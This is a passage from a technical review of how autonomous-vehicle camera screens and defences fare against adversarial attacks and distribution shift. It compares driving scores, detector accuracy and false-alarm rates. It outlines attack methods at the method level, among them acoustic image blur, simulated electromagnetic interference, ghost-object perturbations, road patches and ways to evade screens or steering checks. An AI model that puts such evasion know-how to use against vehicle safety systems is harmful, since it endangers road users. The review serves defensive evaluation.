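| AdvCaT | 0.70 / 40.65 | 4.25 / 44.10 | 4.71 / 54.64 |

The comparison, if anything, favors Jedi and LGS, which faced one adaptive attack each while the wavelet mask faced three. The attack on Jedi was also crude. It computed gradients as if Jedi left the image unchanged, so they gave no information about how to lower a patch's entropy. A better attack might reduce Jedi's 64.40, the only figure in the table where a rival beats the wavelet mask.

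With standard training, LGS did worse against both patches than no defence (24.76 versus 36.99, and 3.51 versus 8.93). Perhaps smoothing removes detail that the object detector needs to find people next to a patch. The attack on the undefended object detector may also have been weaker than it could have been, which would make the baseline of 36.99 too high.

The results were closer on YOLOv8. With adversarial training, the wavelet mask averaged 57.81 over the four attacks and LGS averaged 53.14, a difference of 4.67 points. Zhang and colleagues claim a lead of 10.15 points over earlier defences here, but that is the lead over adversarial training alone. Against AdvCaT, both LGS (60.42) and Jedi (55.38) did better than the wavelet mask (53.07).

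### Clean images, speed and recorded video

The mask did not reduce AP on clean Inria photographs, which was 96.12 compared with 95.96 for adversarial training alone. On COCO, a large dataset of everyday scenes with many kinds of object, mean AP fell from 0.374 to 0.349, a relative loss of about 7%. COCO's mean AP is a stricter measure because it also rewards boxes that fit tightly. People in the Inria photographs are large and easy to recognise by their outline, whereas many COCO objects are small or have fine detail that the mask may blur.

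Traffic signs also have sharp, high-contrast detail to make them stand out, so a mask that blurs strong local contrast could well damage them. The study does not test this, since its targets are people and its images are not road scenes.

AP also gives no alarm rate, because the mask only blurs whatever looks suspicious before the object detector runs. An engineer could add an alarm that goes off when the number of marked pixels exceeds some limit, but AP does not measure how often ordinary street images would exceed that limit. There is therefore no false positive rate to compare with those of the PCA and Fourier detectors.

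The full method took 56.8 milliseconds per image on a gaming graphics card, slightly too slow for one camera at 20 frames a second. The object detector alone took 22.5 milliseconds. A version that processes a single masked copy took 23.3 milliseconds and reached an AP of 78.91 against AdvPatch. Processing the full method's four masked copies in parallel could reduce the delay but would require more hardware.

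Zhang and colleagues also used videos of people wearing the printed AdvTexture and AdvCaT clothes, recorded by the designers of those attacks. Each attack had six videos, with three actors indoors and three outdoors, and the team took 32 frames from each video, for 192 images per attack. The designers had made the clothes to fool an undefended Faster R-CNN, so the attackers in this test did not know about the defense.

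| Defence | AP, AdvTexture | AP, AdvCaT |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.23 | 5.94 |
| Jedi | 80.36 | 92.85 |
| LGS | 0.44 | 98.83 |
| Wavelet mask | 85.94 | 18.95 |
| AT only | 99.01 | 100.00 |
| AT and wavelet mask | 100.00 | 100.00 |

The perfect scores in the last row are mostly due to adversarial training, and the mask added less than one point. On its own, the mask worked well against the bold AdvTexture pattern but mostly missed the camouflage, while LGS did the opposite. Each attack was tested on only six videos, with many similar frames in each, so the scores are too uncertain to justify two decimal places.

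### Attacks that choose their own frequencies

Attackers can decide where in the spectrum to put a perturbation. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2024), in *NumbOD*, built an attack on object detectors that does this explicitly. Besides terms that shift the predicted boxes and turn objects into background, its objective includes

(change in the low wavelet frequencies) − (change in the high wavelet frequencies).

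Minimising this expression moves the perturbation into fine detail, where people are less likely to notice it and where, according to Zhou and colleagues, object detectors are easier to disrupt. With the perturbation bounded at 8/255, Faster R-CNN's mean AP on COCO fell from about 51 to 0.38. Across nine object detectors, mean AP fell to between 0.27 and 5.49.

Zhou and colleagues designed NumbOD to fool both people and models, and did not test it against a screen. The attack favours fine detail, which probably makes it easier to catch with a screen that monitors the late principal components. However, an attacker who expects such a screen could reverse the sign of the frequency term and put the change into broad patterns instead. The attack might then be weaker or easier to see, but the published results do not show by how much.

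Zhang and colleagues tested the wavelet mask against NumbOD. With a standard Faster R-CNN, the mask raised AP for people from 12.25 to only 18.49. This small gain is consistent with the mathematical bound, under which a perturbation of 8 steps is too faint to trigger the mask on a flat surface. Adversarial training alone raised AP to 93.31, and adding the mask made no real difference.

Zhou and colleagues had reached the opposite conclusion about adversarial training. They reported that their attack remained strong against five object detectors they had fine-tuned this way. The two studies used different images and training procedures. Zhang and colleagues used models that Li and co-workers had built specifically for robustness, and brief fine-tuning probably protects much less. A vehicle maker that relies on adversarial training to protect against attacks a screen misses would have to test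 how robust its own model is.

None of these adaptive tests used road images. Carlini and Wagner attacked PCA defences on digits and thumbnails, Bryniarski and colleagues attacked neighbouring-pixel statistics on ImageNet, and Zhang and colleagues swapped a Fourier transform into their mask on pictures of people. A road camera's higher resolution gives a detector more pixels to measure, but also gives an attacker more pixels to adjust. Larger images did not prevent the attack in the ImageNet test, where it succeeded 98.8% of the time at a bound of 2.5 steps, with the false positive rate at 5%.

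## Driving simulation

Sahu and colleagues tested kernel PCA and the variance of the Laplacian on camera frames from a simulated car. They also measured how badly the attacks disrupted the driving, so readers can compare the attacks a detector misses with the harm those attacks could do. None of the attackers knew about any detector.

### Two driving agents on one route

CARLA is an open-source simulator of urban driving. It renders the car's camera images, applies the steering, throttle and brake commands it receives, and moves the surrounding traffic in response. Sahu and colleagues ran it at 20 frames a second on a single 1,130-metre route.

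The two driving agents, Transfuser and Interfuser, ranked near the top of the CARLA Leaderboard, a public competition for driving systems. Transfuser condenses camera images and LiDAR readings into 512 numbers, predicts a series of waypoints from them, and passes the waypoints to a controller. Interfuser also predicts where nearby objects are and which traffic rules apply, and its safety controller uses these predictions to limit the car's actions. The attacks altered only the camera images, so both agents still received correct LiDAR data.

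The driving score is the percentage of the route completed, multiplied by a factor that starts at 1 and shrinks with every infraction. The published scores fit a factor of 0.7 for running a red light and between 0.5 and 0.65 for a collision, depending on what the car hits. A car that finishes the route but runs one red light scores 70, and one that finishes with four collisions at 0.6 each scores 13. Without an attack, Transfuser scored 100. Interfuser committed no infractions either but scored 74.24, because it made so many unnecessary stops that it ran out of time.

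### Blur, ghost objects and coloured strips

The blur attack comes from Ji, Cheng and colleagues (2021), in *Poltergeist*. Sound at the resonant frequency of an image stabiliser's motion sensors makes them report motion while the camera is still, and the stabiliser then blurs the picture by correcting for it. For a false sideways acceleration a, the length of the blur in the image is

L = f·a·T² / (2u),

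where f is the focal length, T the exposure time and u the distance to the object. Doubling the exposure, as a camera might at dusk, makes the blur four times as long.

Ji and colleagues search for the blur that makes an object detector miss a car, report one that isn't there, or mislabel one. Sahu and colleagues describe blur transformations but no such search. A well-chosen blur might do the same damage while removing less detail, which would make it harder to detect than the blur they tested.

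The ghost-object attack, SNAL, is named after *Steal Now and Attack Later* (2024). It is purely digital and adds a pattern, bounded here at ε = 4 or 8 out of 255, that makes a perception model detect objects that do not exist. The attacker does not need access to the driving agent's internals.

The third attack imitates electromagnetic interference (ESIA, for electromagnetic signal injection attack). A camera sends its image row by row, and each pixel on the sensor records only red, green or blue, in a fixed alternating pattern. If interference causes the loss of a row, the rows after it move up by one and the processor assigns their values to the wrong colours. Liao, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Is Your Autonomous Vehicle Safe?*, simulate this by swapping colour values within chosen strips of the image. Red and blue each take the value of green, and green takes a mixture of red and blue.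 A bright red pixel with values (200, 30, 40) becomes roughly (30, 120, 30), which is dark green. A grey pixel has three equal values and does not change, so a strip can alter the colour of a traffic light while barely changing the tarmac.

Liao and colleagues checked the simulation against real interference on 100 photographs at three strengths. They found no significant difference in how much each reduced the accuracy of a range of object detectors. This supports the simulation but does not prove that the images are alike. In *Lightweight Detection of Electromagnetic Signal Injection Attacks on Image Sensors*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) observed that real interference also leaves noisy dots. They detect the interference from light-shielded pixels because ordinary pixels vary too much with the scene. The simulation leaves these dots out, so a statistic that reacts to fine noise might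 do better against the real attack than against the simulation.

### How badly the agents drove

Sahu and colleagues attacked every frame, every fourth frame or every eleventh frame. The table gives the driving score for each case, in that order.

| Attack | Transfuser | Interfuser |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 100 | 74.24 |
| Blur | 0.13 / 18 / 36 | 1.47 / 26.13 / 70 |
| Ghost objects, ε = 4 | 23.4 / 1.13 / 60 | 70 / 70 / 42 |
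| Ghost objects, ε = 8 | 5.44 / 21.6 / 60 | 50 / 35 / 42 |
| Interference, low | 12.96 / 12.96 / 60 | 70 / 100 / 60 |
| Interference, medium | 69.89 / 100 / 21.6 | 100 / 42 / 70 |
| Interference, high | 0.26 / 100 / 21.6 | 60 / 12.6 / 100 |

Continuous blur was the most destructive attack for both agents. Transfuser had 11 collisions and ran three red lights before it got stuck about two thirds of the way along the route. Interfuser completed only 9% of the route and spent 45% of its driving outside its lane.

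With blur, the score fell steadily as the attacker altered more frames. The other two attacks showed no such trend. At ε = 4, altering every fourth frame gave Transfuser seven collisions and a score of 1.13, while altering every frame gave three collisions and a score of 23.4. Sahu and colleagues suggest that the result depends on whether the perturbation happens to cover something important.

Chance may explain as much. The infraction counts are whole numbers, so each setting was probably run only once, and a slightly different steering command at one moment changes the traffic the car meets afterwards. Three of Interfuser's runs under interference scored 100, well above its score with no attack. The strips may have prevented some of its unnecessary stops, but differences of 30 points are more likely normal variation between runs. The table is therefore a poor guide to which setting is worse.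 It is better evidence that the attacks cause crashes, since 24 of the 36 attacked runs included at least one collision and neither of the unattacked runs did, although two runs on one short route are a small control group.

The driving score also gives similar values to barely moving and crashing, although the two failures call for different responses. Under continuous strong interference, Transfuser completed 0.26% of the route, about three metres, and hit nothing. It scored 0.26, almost the same as the 0.13 it received for 11 collisions. Small drops in the score can be misleading too. Interfuser ran a red light in several runs where its score fell only from 74.24 to 70.

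### What the simple statistics caught

For the detection test, Sahu and colleagues recorded images while Transfuser drove, then added the attacks to them. Each sample contains views from three cameras at two successive moments, and its correct label depends on the later one. The detectors had to classify each sample as one of four types. The test set had 1,780 normal samples and 890 of each attack, all from a different route than the training set.

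The last three columns below give the share of each attack that received the correct label. CoP and CoRP are the two versions of kernel PCA by Fang and colleagues, and LAP4 is the variance of the Laplacian.

| Detector | Accuracy | Normal samples flagged | Blur | Ghost objects | Interference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CoP | 40.2% | 99.3% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| CoRP | 40.0% | 100% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
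| LAP4 | 58.5% | 10.2% | 100% | 0% | 12% |
| CyberDet | 98.1% | 2.5% | 100% | 99.3% | 95.7% |
| AD² | 100% | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Kernel PCA's 100% for interference looks like a success, but CoP also gave the interference label to 74.7% of the samples that were not interference. There were 3,560 of these, so about 2,660 received the label wrongly. CoP labelled every blurred sample correctly, which leaves only the normal and ghost-object samples, 2,670 in all. Nearly every one of them must have received the interference label. The other published rates allow a full reconstruction of CoP's answers:

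| True type | Labelled normal | Labelled blur | Labelled interference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Normal | 12 | 0 | 1,768 |
| Blur | 0 | 890 | 0 |
| Ghost objects | 0 | 0 | 890 |
| Interference | 0 | 0 | 890 |

CoP therefore separated blurred images from all others and labelled nearly all the others as interference. CoRP labelled every other image as interference, and none as normal. Either version would detect blur perfectly on this test set if an engineer ignored its interference label, but neither could distinguish interference or ghost objects from ordinary driving. This is consistent with a two-dimensional plot of the kernel PCA features, where the blurred samples partly separate from the rest while the other two attacks lie among the normal samples.

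LAP4 also detects blur reliably, as expected from the mathematics. It found every blurred sample and mislabeled only 0.8% of the others as blurred. Its 12% detection rate for interference is much less useful, because it also flagged 10% of normal samples as some kind of attack. It flagged ghost-object samples no more often than normal ones, at a rate between 6% and 10%, as implied by the published figures.

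Combining many frames would not make LAP4 an effective screen. It flagged between 12% and 15% of interference samples, including those it misclassified as blur. If its errors were independent from frame to frame, it would raise at least one alarm in 92% to 96% of seconds of interference, but also in 88% of seconds of normal driving.

Sahu and colleagues' supplement gives the formulas for LAP4 and kernel PCA but does not explain how they set the thresholds or turned a single score into four labels. The thresholds matter here, because a poor choice could have produced some of the zeros in the table. The published AUC values do not settle the question. To within a few thousandths, each equals

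(true positive rate + 1 − false positive rate) / 2,

which is the result of computing an AUC from a detector's final labels instead of its scores. An AUC of 0.5 for ghost objects therefore means only that the detector never used that label. It does not show that the score itself carries no information about the attack.

### Two detectors that learned the attacks

CyberDet starts from much the same information as LAP4. It computes differences between neighbouring pixels, then differences of those differences, and gives them to a ResNet, a standard convolutional network. It recognised 99.3% of ghost-object samples, while LAP4 recognised none. The attack evidently leaves traces in the differences between pixels, but LAP4 loses them by reducing the whole image to one variance.

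AD² is a small transformer that checks for inconsistencies across the image and between the two moments. It labelled all 4,450 test samples correctly. It has 1.1 million parameters, compared with 23.5 million for CyberDet, and takes 0.16 milliseconds per sample, compared with 0.26 for CyberDet on the same graphics card. The memory saved could matter in a car, but the difference in speed hardly matters because both models take less than 1% of the 50 milliseconds between frames.

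CyberDet flagged 2.5% of normal samples, which at 20 frames a second would be one false alarm every two seconds. AD² flagged none of 1,780, but even if the samples were independent, this result would be consistent with a true rate of up to about 0.17%, or one false alarm every 30 seconds. The uncertainty is larger than that because the samples were taken one second apart on a single route and so are not independent.

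Both networks also had an advantage over the simple statistics because they had trained on examples of the three attacks used to test them. The change of route shows that they did not just memorise the streets, but not that they would detect a fourth attack or the same three in real photographs. Rendered images may also contain less noise than images from a real sensor, which would make a perturbation of 4 steps easier to detect. Training on two attacks and testing on the third would have been a simple way to measure how well the networks generalise to new attacks.

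An informed attacker might still evade both networks, as Bryniarski and colleagues evaded a small neural network that also worked on differences between neighbouring pixels.

### When a perception error becomes a driving error

A model's wrong output does not always change how the car drives. Wong, Li and colleagues (2025) showed this in *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning*, using patches on the road surface in CARLA. They chose three other agents from the Leaderboard, TCP, NEAT and Rails, which use cameras but no LiDAR. The attacker knew each agent's perception model in full but not the rest of its software. Some patches were designed to make the car stop and others to make it leave its lane.

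The stopping patches worked on all three agents. Three repeated runs against TCP gave the same result, while a patch of random noise had no such effect. A patch that was not adjusted for the simulator's lighting also failed. The conditions were favourable, since Wong and colleagues switched off lighting effects on the patch itself to control its colours.

Wong and colleagues tried the steering patches on TCP and NEAT, and at first every patch failed even though it misled the model. On a straight road, for example, TCP's model planned a left turn, but the car did not turn. TCP and NEAT compare the model's planned direction with the direction of the next GPS point on the route, and use the GPS direction if the two differ too much. A controller between the model and the steering wheel can also damp a sudden change. When they disabled TCP's rules, the patches pushed the car out of its lane. The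 patches still failed on NEAT with its rules disabled, probably because of its controller. Wong and colleagues calculate that TCP's GPS rule alone makes a steering attack impossible at 30% or more of the locations in the simulated town.

These rules need a route whose points are reliable and close enough together to show where the car should go. CARLA provides such a route, but one may not be available on a road with a temporary diversion. An attacker who knew the rules could also aim for a deviation too small to trigger them, and this study did not test that case.

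In these runs, a screen that missed a steering patch on TCP would have caused no harm, but one that missed a stopping patch would have left the car standing in the road. Detecting the stopping patch helps only if the car has a better response than stopping. If the alarm triggers an emergency stop, the attacker gets the same result whether the patch fools the model or sets off the alarm.

### Errors in distance

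Errors in estimated distance are harder to catch with a rule about direction. In *Revisiting Adversarial Perception Attacks and Defense Methods on Autonomous Driving Systems*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) attacked the model in OpenPilot, a driver-assistance system in commercial use. In recorded video, they altered the image region around the car ahead and measured how much its estimated distance changed. A positive error means the car seems farther away than it is.

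The strongest attack, a version of projected gradient descent called Auto-PGD, produced an average error of 34.45 metres when the car ahead was within 20 metres and about 8 metres when it was farther away. The error was probably larger at close range because a nearby car fills more of the image, which gives the attacker more pixels to change. A late reaction is also most dangerous at this range. Random noise caused an error of only 0.30 metres at close range.

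Chen and colleagues found almost the reverse order when they tested stop-sign detection with the object detector YOLOv8. Random noise reduced its mean average precision to 70.5, while Auto-PGD left it at 95.1. The same kind of image change can be harmless to one model in the car and damaging to another. A screen that scores only the image cannot distinguish these cases, so the engineer setting its threshold has to decide which tasks to protect.

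Several defences reduced the close-range error but made distant cars seem too near. The table gives the average error in metres under Auto-PGD.

| Defence | Car ahead at 0–20 m | Car ahead at 60–80 m |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 34.45 | 8.49 |
| Median blur | 25.57 | 2.20 |
| Random resizing, padding or noise | 5.04 | −21.25 |
| Adversarial training on mixed attacks | 5.84 | 1.47 |
| Restoration with a diffusion model | 4.98 | −3.77 |

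Random changes to the image made a car 70 metres away appear about 49 metres away, which could cause unnecessary braking. The adversarially trained model did well in this test but had an average error of −43.04 metres at the same range under plain random noise. Diffusion restoration, which uses an image-generating model to rebuild a clean picture, was accurate at both ranges but took one to two seconds per image. At 50 kilometres an hour, a car travels 14 to 28 metres in that time.

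A screen could limit some of these side effects by activating a defence only after an alarm. Without an alarm, the vehicle would process images as usual and avoid the defence's errors at long range. The screen would have to detect changes confined to one car in the picture, which a statistic of the whole frame may well miss.

This test involved no driving, so it does not show how often a distance error would lead to a collision. A tracker or a second sensor might reject the distance reading if a car appeared to jump 30 metres ahead. An attacker could try to avoid such a jump by increasing the error gradually.

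### Brief attacks and slow alarms

Engineers often reduce false alarms by acting only when several frames in a row look suspicious, but this rule can miss a dangerous intermittent attack. When Sahu and colleagues blurred every fourth frame, Transfuser had three collisions even though no two attacked frames were adjacent. A vehicle that required two consecutive alarms would not have responded to the attack, even if its screen had flagged every blurred frame.

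Counting alarms over a longer period works better. When every fourth frame is blurred, five of the 20 frames in each second are attacked. If LAP4's blur alarm has a false positive rate of 0.8% and errors are independent, a rule requiring at least three alarms in one second would be triggered falsely about once every half hour. In real driving, this would probably happen more often, because one blurry stretch of road affects many frames. Blurring every eleventh frame produces at most two alarms a second, so the rule would miss it, even though Transfuser still had two collisions under that attack. Requiring only two alarms would detect the attack in some seconds, but would also produce a false alarm roughly every 1.5 minutes.

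Ghost objects are the more serious problem for simple statistics. When a screen flags attacked frames no more often than normal ones, no rule for counting alarms helps. Transfuser had at least one collision in all six runs with this attack, and Interfuser in four of six. Interference that the screen missed caused harm less consistently. Transfuser finished the route without an infraction in two of its nine runs, and Interfuser in three.

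Sahu and colleagues tested the detectors only on recorded images and left the response to an alarm for future work, so their driving-test scores do not include the effect of a detector. At 50 kilometres an hour, a car moves about 0.7 metres between frames and would travel about 14 metres if a detector took a full second to confirm an anomaly. A closed-loop test with the detector connected to a fallback controller could measure whether the remaining distance is enough, which depends on how the vehicle responds.

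## Driving footage without an attacker

In a working vehicle, almost all the frames a screen checks would be free of tampering, but some would still look unlike the training data. An alarm on a snowy road is correct if the screen is meant to report anomalous inputs. But the alarm is useful only if the perception model does worse in snow and the vehicle has a better option than continuing carefully.

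### Rain, darkness and unfamiliar places

A covariate shift is a change in how familiar things look. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) gives weather, lighting and sensor characteristics as typical causes. A semantic shift introduces things absent from the training data, such as a sofa on the road. Both shifts can happen together. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) mentions a car that takes a tunnel under a river because the bridge on its planned route is closed.

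The formulas suggest that fog and poor focus should lower both the variance of the Laplacian and the late-component score, because they remove fine detail. At night the camera amplifies a weak signal, and the added noise should raise both. Glare turns part of the frame almost uniformly white, which removes detail there but changes the broad pattern of light and dark. Rain can push the scores either way, since streaks add edges while water on the windscreen blurs the view. An alarm triggered only by high scores would therefore miss fog and might stay on throughout a night drive.

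In *Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Input Monitoring in Autonomous Driving*, Keser, Orhan and colleagues (2025) checked whether alarms coincide with errors. They used features from vision foundation models, which are large networks pre-trained on varied images. They modelled the features of normal street scenes in several ways, including average cosine similarity and a mixture of Gaussians, and scored new images by how well they fitted. Discarding the worst-fitting images notably improved segmentation accuracy on the rest. The alarms were therefore useful on average, though the network may have segmented some of the flagged images well.

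Telling bad weather from good is difficult on real images. *From Local Geometry to Global Pseudo Labeling for Robust Positive Unlabeled Learning* (2026) used features from DINOv2, one of these foundation models, to separate normal from adverse conditions in the ACDC driving data set, and reached an AUC of 0.83. If the scores followed bell curves of equal width, the method would catch about 16% of adverse frames at a false positive rate of 1%. This low detection rate matters less for weather than for an attack, because rain usually lasts for minutes and a vehicle can average over many frames.

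### DeepRoad's test on rain and snow

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *DeepRoad*, built an early PCA screen for driving images. It passes each image through VGGNet, a network pre-trained on photographs, and extracts two sets of numbers. The content features are the outputs F of one inner layer. The style features come from another layer and record how its feature maps vary together,

G = F Fᵀ,

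which captures texture. PCA reduces the combined list to three numbers, and the score is the average distance to the 100 nearest of 600 training images. DeepRoad therefore keeps only the leading components and ignores the late ones on which Hendrycks and Gimpel's screen relies.

The training images showed sunny roads. With a threshold of 2.5, the screen flagged 100% of rainy images, 85% of snowy ones and 21% of new sunny ones. When Zhang and colleagues skipped VGGNet and applied PCA to the images directly, training images surrounded the rainy and snowy ones, so distance no longer separated them. This result favours features over raw pixels, at least with only three components.

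At 20 frames a second, the 21% would mean about four false alarms a second. The perfect score for rain also calls for caution, because the sunny images came from one driving data set, while the data listing gives a single YouTube video for hard rain and another for heavy snow. Each video had its own camera, location and compression, and any of these could have contributed to the gap.

PCA also had an unusual advantage because Zhang and colleagues ran it on 600 training images and 600 new images together. They argued that a large training set would otherwise dominate the components. If the two groups differ consistently, that difference is a large source of variance and will probably show up among the leading components. A vehicle driving into snow does not yet have 600 images of the new conditions, and at 20 frames a second it would need 30 seconds to collect them.

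Another part of the study illustrates why a correct weather alarm may not be useful. Zhang and colleagues used a generative network to turn sunny frames into snowy ones, then counted how often a steering model changed its angle by more than 10 degrees. A model called Autumn did so 11,635 times, and one called Rwightman did so 334 times. The same snow alarm would therefore help a car running Autumn but would mostly be unnecessary in one running Rwightman.

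### A threshold from a chosen false alarm rate

DeepRoad's threshold was chosen after looking at the distances. In *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems*, Stocco, Calzana and colleagues (2019) instead set the threshold from the false alarm rate they are willing to accept. Their tool, SelfOracle, trains an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short code and rebuilds it. The score is the average squared difference between the original and rebuilt pixels, a non-linear analogue of the PCA reconstruction residual.

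If each pixel's error follows a bell curve with its own spread, the sum of the squares approximately follows a gamma distribution, a skewed curve that covers only positive values. SelfOracle fits the curve's two parameters to errors from normal driving. For an acceptable false alarm rate ε, the threshold is

θ = F⁻¹(1 − ε),

where F(x) is the share of the fitted curve below x. In the paper's example, the fitted shape is 15 and the rate is 392. The average error is then 0.038, and the threshold works out at 0.056 for ε = 5% and 0.065 for ε = 1%.

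Stocco and colleagues tested SelfOracle in the Udacity driving simulator with three tracks and three steering models. They ran each combination in normal conditions and in seven versions with rain, snow, fog or a day-night cycle, for a total of 72 runs. SelfOracle averages its score over several frames to suppress brief spikes. An alarm counted as true if it came in a window of about three seconds that ended at least four seconds before the car crashed or left the road, and as false in any other window.

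The table gives results for two autoencoders, an LSTM (a network that predicts each frame from earlier ones), and DeepRoad, which the team reimplemented because its code was unavailable.

| Method | Chosen rate ε | False alarms, normal conditions | False alarms, changed weather or light | Crashes and road departures predicted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Variational autoencoder | 5% | 4.6% | 11.9% | 77.0% |
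| Variational autoencoder | 1% | 0.2% | 5.2% | 55.9% |
| Simple autoencoder | 5% | 5.2% | 10.6% | 72.4% |
| Simple autoencoder | 1% | 0.2% | 5.3% | 59.7% |
| LSTM | 5% | 0% | 0.7% | 9.8% |
| DeepRoad | 5% | 5.4% | 9.7% | 32.7% |
| DeepRoad | 1% | 4.0% | 6.3% | 20.9% |

In normal conditions, the two autoencoders had false alarm rates close to 5% at the 5% setting and below 1% at the 1% setting. The paper's introduction pairs the 77% with a false alarm rate of 1%, but the results give 4.6% at that threshold. In changed weather or light, the variational autoencoder produced 26 times as many false alarms at its stricter setting as it did in normal conditions. Many of these alarms may have correctly flagged fog or darkness in the image, but the car did not crash. Only 28% of the variational autoencoder's alarms at the 5% setting came before a crash or road departure.

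The LSTM shows how AUC can mislead. Its AUC was 0.915, close to the variational autoencoder's 0.924, yet it predicted under 10% of crashes because the fitted curve set the threshold too high. DeepRoad's threshold was too low at the 1% setting, which produced four times the chosen false alarm rate. Its score is an average of distances, so there was less reason to expect a gamma curve to fit.

SelfOracle predicted crashes almost as well six seconds ahead as shortly before them. Stocco and colleagues suspect this is partly because the altered tracks look fairly unusual throughout. SelfOracle may mainly have detected bad conditions, in which crashes are more common, rather than signs of a particular crash.

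### Unexpected objects

A strange object on the road may cover only a few pixels, so detecting it calls for local scores. In *AD4AD*, Genilotti, Stropeni and colleagues (2026) compared eight visual anomaly detectors, most of them known from factory inspection, on AnoVox, a synthetic data set made with CARLA. The version they used has 1,850 frames from ten road scenes, and about 15% of the frames contain an object that does not belong on the road. The detectors learned from normal frames only.

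Three of the eight detectors use covariance or distance. PaDiM fits a Gaussian distribution to the features at each position in the image and computes the Mahalanobis distance of new features from it. PatchCore stores representative features of normal image patches and measures the distance from each new patch to its nearest stored neighbours. CFA also stores normal patch features, but first adapts them so that they lie in tight spheres. In the table below, the frame scores measure how well each detector recognised that a frame contained an anomaly. The pixel score, the area under the precision-recall curve for single pixels, measures how well the detector located the object. The table also includes Tiny-Dinomaly, which reconstructs features instead of measuring distances, for comparison.

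| Detector | Feature network | Frame AUC | Frame F1 | Pixel score | Memory (MB) | Time per image (ms) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PaDiM | MobileNet | 0.96 | 0.81 | 0.46 | 13.3 | 45 |
| PaDiM | WideResNet | 0.98 | 0.91 | 0.28 | 3,900 | 24,000 |
| PatchCore | MobileNet | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 38.4 | 50 |
| PatchCore | WideResNet | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.09 | 184.3 | 333 |
| CFA | MobileNet | 0.91 | 0.74 | 0.47 | 6.8 | 18 |
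| CFA | WideResNet | 0.96 | 0.86 | 0.68 | 148 | 195 |
| Tiny-Dinomaly | DeiT-Tiny | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.66 | 37.6 | 19 |

PaDiM's covariance matrices require a lot of computation when the feature network is large. The WideResNet version takes 24 seconds per image on an Intel i5 system, which is too slow to use in a car. The MobileNet version just fits into the 50 milliseconds between frames, and its frame AUC is only 0.02 lower.

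PatchCore was the best of the three at finding anomalous frames and the worst at locating the object. Genilotti and colleagues attribute the poor localisation to PatchCore storing patches without their positions in the image. It also means PatchCore may have responded to something other than the object in those frames. The F1 scores are upper limits, because each uses the threshold that worked best on the test set.

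Genilotti and colleagues inspected the anomaly maps of Dinomaly, the strongest method overall, and found that it tended to miss small or distant objects and that curves in the road could produce a wrong map. Missing distant objects is a concern for driving because, at speed, those are the objects the vehicle still has time to avoid.

In *Vision Foundation Model Embedding-Based Semantic Anomaly Detection*, Ronecker, Foutter and colleagues (2025) looked at harder cases, in which every part of the scene is familiar but the combination is odd. Their CARLA scenes include a stop sign printed on a billboard and a truck carrying traffic lights, along with plainly foreign objects such as robots. DINOv2 turns each image into 256 patches with 384 numbers per patch. The detector compares each patch with stored patches from nominal scenes (ones the vehicle has already handled safely) and flags any patch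 whose best match is too weak. A second version first outlines whole objects and averages the patches within each outline. Both versions can remove very small flagged areas as probable noise.

An anomaly counted as detected if the overlap between the flagged area and the true area was at least 30% of their combined area. After the noise filter, the patch version detected 36% of anomalies and raised a false alarm on 36% of normal frames. The object version detected 44% of anomalies, with false alarms on 17% of normal frames. A late-2024 version of GPT-4o, a general-purpose model, detected 33%, with false alarms on 3%. Newer models may well do better.

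Detection rates depended heavily on the kind of anomaly. The patch version found 57% of the foreign objects but only 4% of the stop signs on billboards, while the object version found 17% of those signs. In one case, a truck with traffic lights, the patch version flagged the unfamiliar truck but not the lights. False alarms often fell on vegetation or unusual buildings, so a change of location can cause them even when the road is clear. Ronecker and colleagues also found that the best threshold varied by scenario.

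### What a 1% false positive rate means on the road

A camera recording 20 frames a second produces 72,000 frames an hour. At a false positive rate of 1%, that gives 720 false alarms an hour, and the object-based detector's 17% rate would give over 12,000.

The rarer anomalies are, the less likely an alarm is to be correct. Suppose a detector catches 95% of anomalous frames and flags 1% of normal ones. If 15% of frames are anomalous, as in AnoVox, about 94% of its alarms are correct. If one frame in 10,000 is anomalous, fewer than 1% of its alarms are correct.

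Requiring three flagged frames in a row looks like a cheap remedy. If errors were independent, the chance of three at once would be

0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.000001,

or about one false alarm every 14 hours. The rule delays a true alarm by only two frames, a tenth of a second.

Consecutive frames are far from independent. They show nearly the same scene, so whatever made one frame look odd is usually still there in the next. Suppose that a camera records 20 frames a second, that 1% of normal frames are flagged, and that a flagged frame has a 90% chance of being followed by another. The 720 flagged frames an hour then form about 72 runs with an average length of ten. If an alarm requires three flagged frames in a row, 81% of the runs are long enough to trigger one, which gives 58 false alarms an hour. Reducing that to one an hour would require around 42 flagged frames in a row. That takes about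 2.1 seconds, in which a car at 50 kilometres an hour travels 29 metres.

Real runs can be much longer. The same 720 frames could be a single tunnel that takes 36 seconds to drive through, so the false positive rate per frame does not determine how often the vehicle reacts. Tests on driving footage should also count separate alarms per hour. Similarity between neighbouring frames can also distort the threshold. When Ronecker and colleagues scored nominal images to set their threshold, they left out all images from the same sequence as the one being scored, because a near-identical neighbour would have made that image look too normal and led to a threshold that was too low.

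Ji, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024) combine frames more flexibly in *An Expert Ensemble for Detecting Anomalous Scenes, Interactions, and Behaviors*. They treat the scores of several detectors as noisy measurements and merge them with a Kalman filter, which updates a running estimate at every frame. They also object to the habit of rescaling each test video's scores to run from 0 to 1. A car cannot do this during a drive, because it would need scores from frames it hasn't seen yet. Rescaling also gives the oddest frame of an uneventful trip the same score as a crash.

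### One threshold for weather and attacks

*Real-time Out-of-distribution Detection in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems* (Cai and Koutsoukos, 2020) comes closest to testing weather and attacks together. Its method sets aside some normal images for calibration and gives each new frame a p-value, the share of calibration images that look at least as strange as that frame. A p-value of 0.01 means one calibration image in a hundred looks at least as strange.

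Alarms based on one frame would be too frequent, so the method accumulates evidence over several p-values. One of the formulas it builds on is

M = Π κ · pᵢ^(κ−1), with κ between 0 and 1.

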